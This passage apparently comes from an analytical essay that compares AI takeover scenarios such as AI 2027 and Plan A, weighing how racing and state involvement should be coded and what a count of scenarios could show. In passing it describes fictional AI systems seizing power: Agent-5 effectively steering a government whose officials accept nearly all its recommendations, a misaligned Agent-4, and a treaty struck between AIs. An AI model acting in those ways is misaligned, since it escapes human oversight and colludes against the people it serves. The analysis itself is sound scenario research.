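Race intensity reaches 3 in six of the eight rows, but those stories end very differently, as do the stories with a high level of state involvement. The direction of state involvement separates the outcomes better. People keep at least some control where the state restrains an untrusted model at the critical moment, and lose it where the state only speeds things up. This is partly true by definition, because that restraint is often what saves people in these stories. The pattern still suggests that "nationalized" describes a scenario poorly unless the coder adds what the government did with its power.

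The direction of state involvement can change within a scenario, so a classification should also record when each direction applies. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the US government goes from restraining OpenBrain to speeding it up within about a month. Capture of the government by an AI needs particular care because it can look like strong state control. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the government is formally in charge and Agent-5 still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations.

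Plan A doesn't fit the scale of involvement very well. Companies still own and train their models, but both governments cap how capable those models may be and raise the cap at the same rate. This gives the governments more control than an ordinary security rule would, but less than a share in management would. An analyst who often saw such cases could add a level for regulators who can veto a project but don't run it.

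### What a count would mean

It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the tables that racing causes most AI disasters, even though it is a probable cause of something bad in five of the eight rows. Six of the rows come from only three scenarios, all written by the same group or with its help, and four of those six cover the two sides in each of two endings to one story. Splitting *AI 2027* into monthly decisions could produce fifty more rows without adding any evidence.

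The stories also influence one another. According to 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. Later writers have borrowed its companies, its stolen model and its treaty between AIs. If the next ten scenarios all include a Chinese theft, that may be only because the idea was memorable.

A crucial entry in the tables may depend on which branch of a scenario the author chose. Kokotajlo liked the competing-AIs scenario but found its rapid upheaval and grand treaty a bit too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. Either version would have changed several entries without any change in the real world.

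A count of scenarios can still help us study the people who write them. If nearly every scenario has a race in which the rival is weeks or months behind, researchers may be neglecting races with a gap of years, or cases where the rival isn't interested in racing. The right response is to write the missing scenarios and see whether they make sense.

### Which coding to use

The cases support recording racing as a separate dimension when comparing scenarios. Only this option works for Plan A, the brain in a box and both endings of *AI 2027* without assuming what effect racing has. Coders should record a value for racing at each important decision, and put the lead, the speed of progress, the number of competitors and the state's role in separate columns.

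An explanation of a single takeover should use the remove-the-rival test, which asks what would have happened without the rival, and name the step at which racing made a difference. In AI 2027, for example, the story gives reasonable support to the claim that the committee would probably have stopped using Agent-4 without China. That claim is specific enough to dispute, while "racing caused the takeover" is too vague to be much use. The evidence that racing made Agent-4 misaligned is much weaker.

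Calling racing a condition is most useful when discussing risk in general, before anyone knows which decision will matter. A government that wants to prevent AI takeover has good reason to reduce racing even if most races would end without one. But it should expect a truce to help mainly by giving people more time to decide what to do with a model they doubt. They would still need to find out whether the model was misaligned and know how to build a better one.
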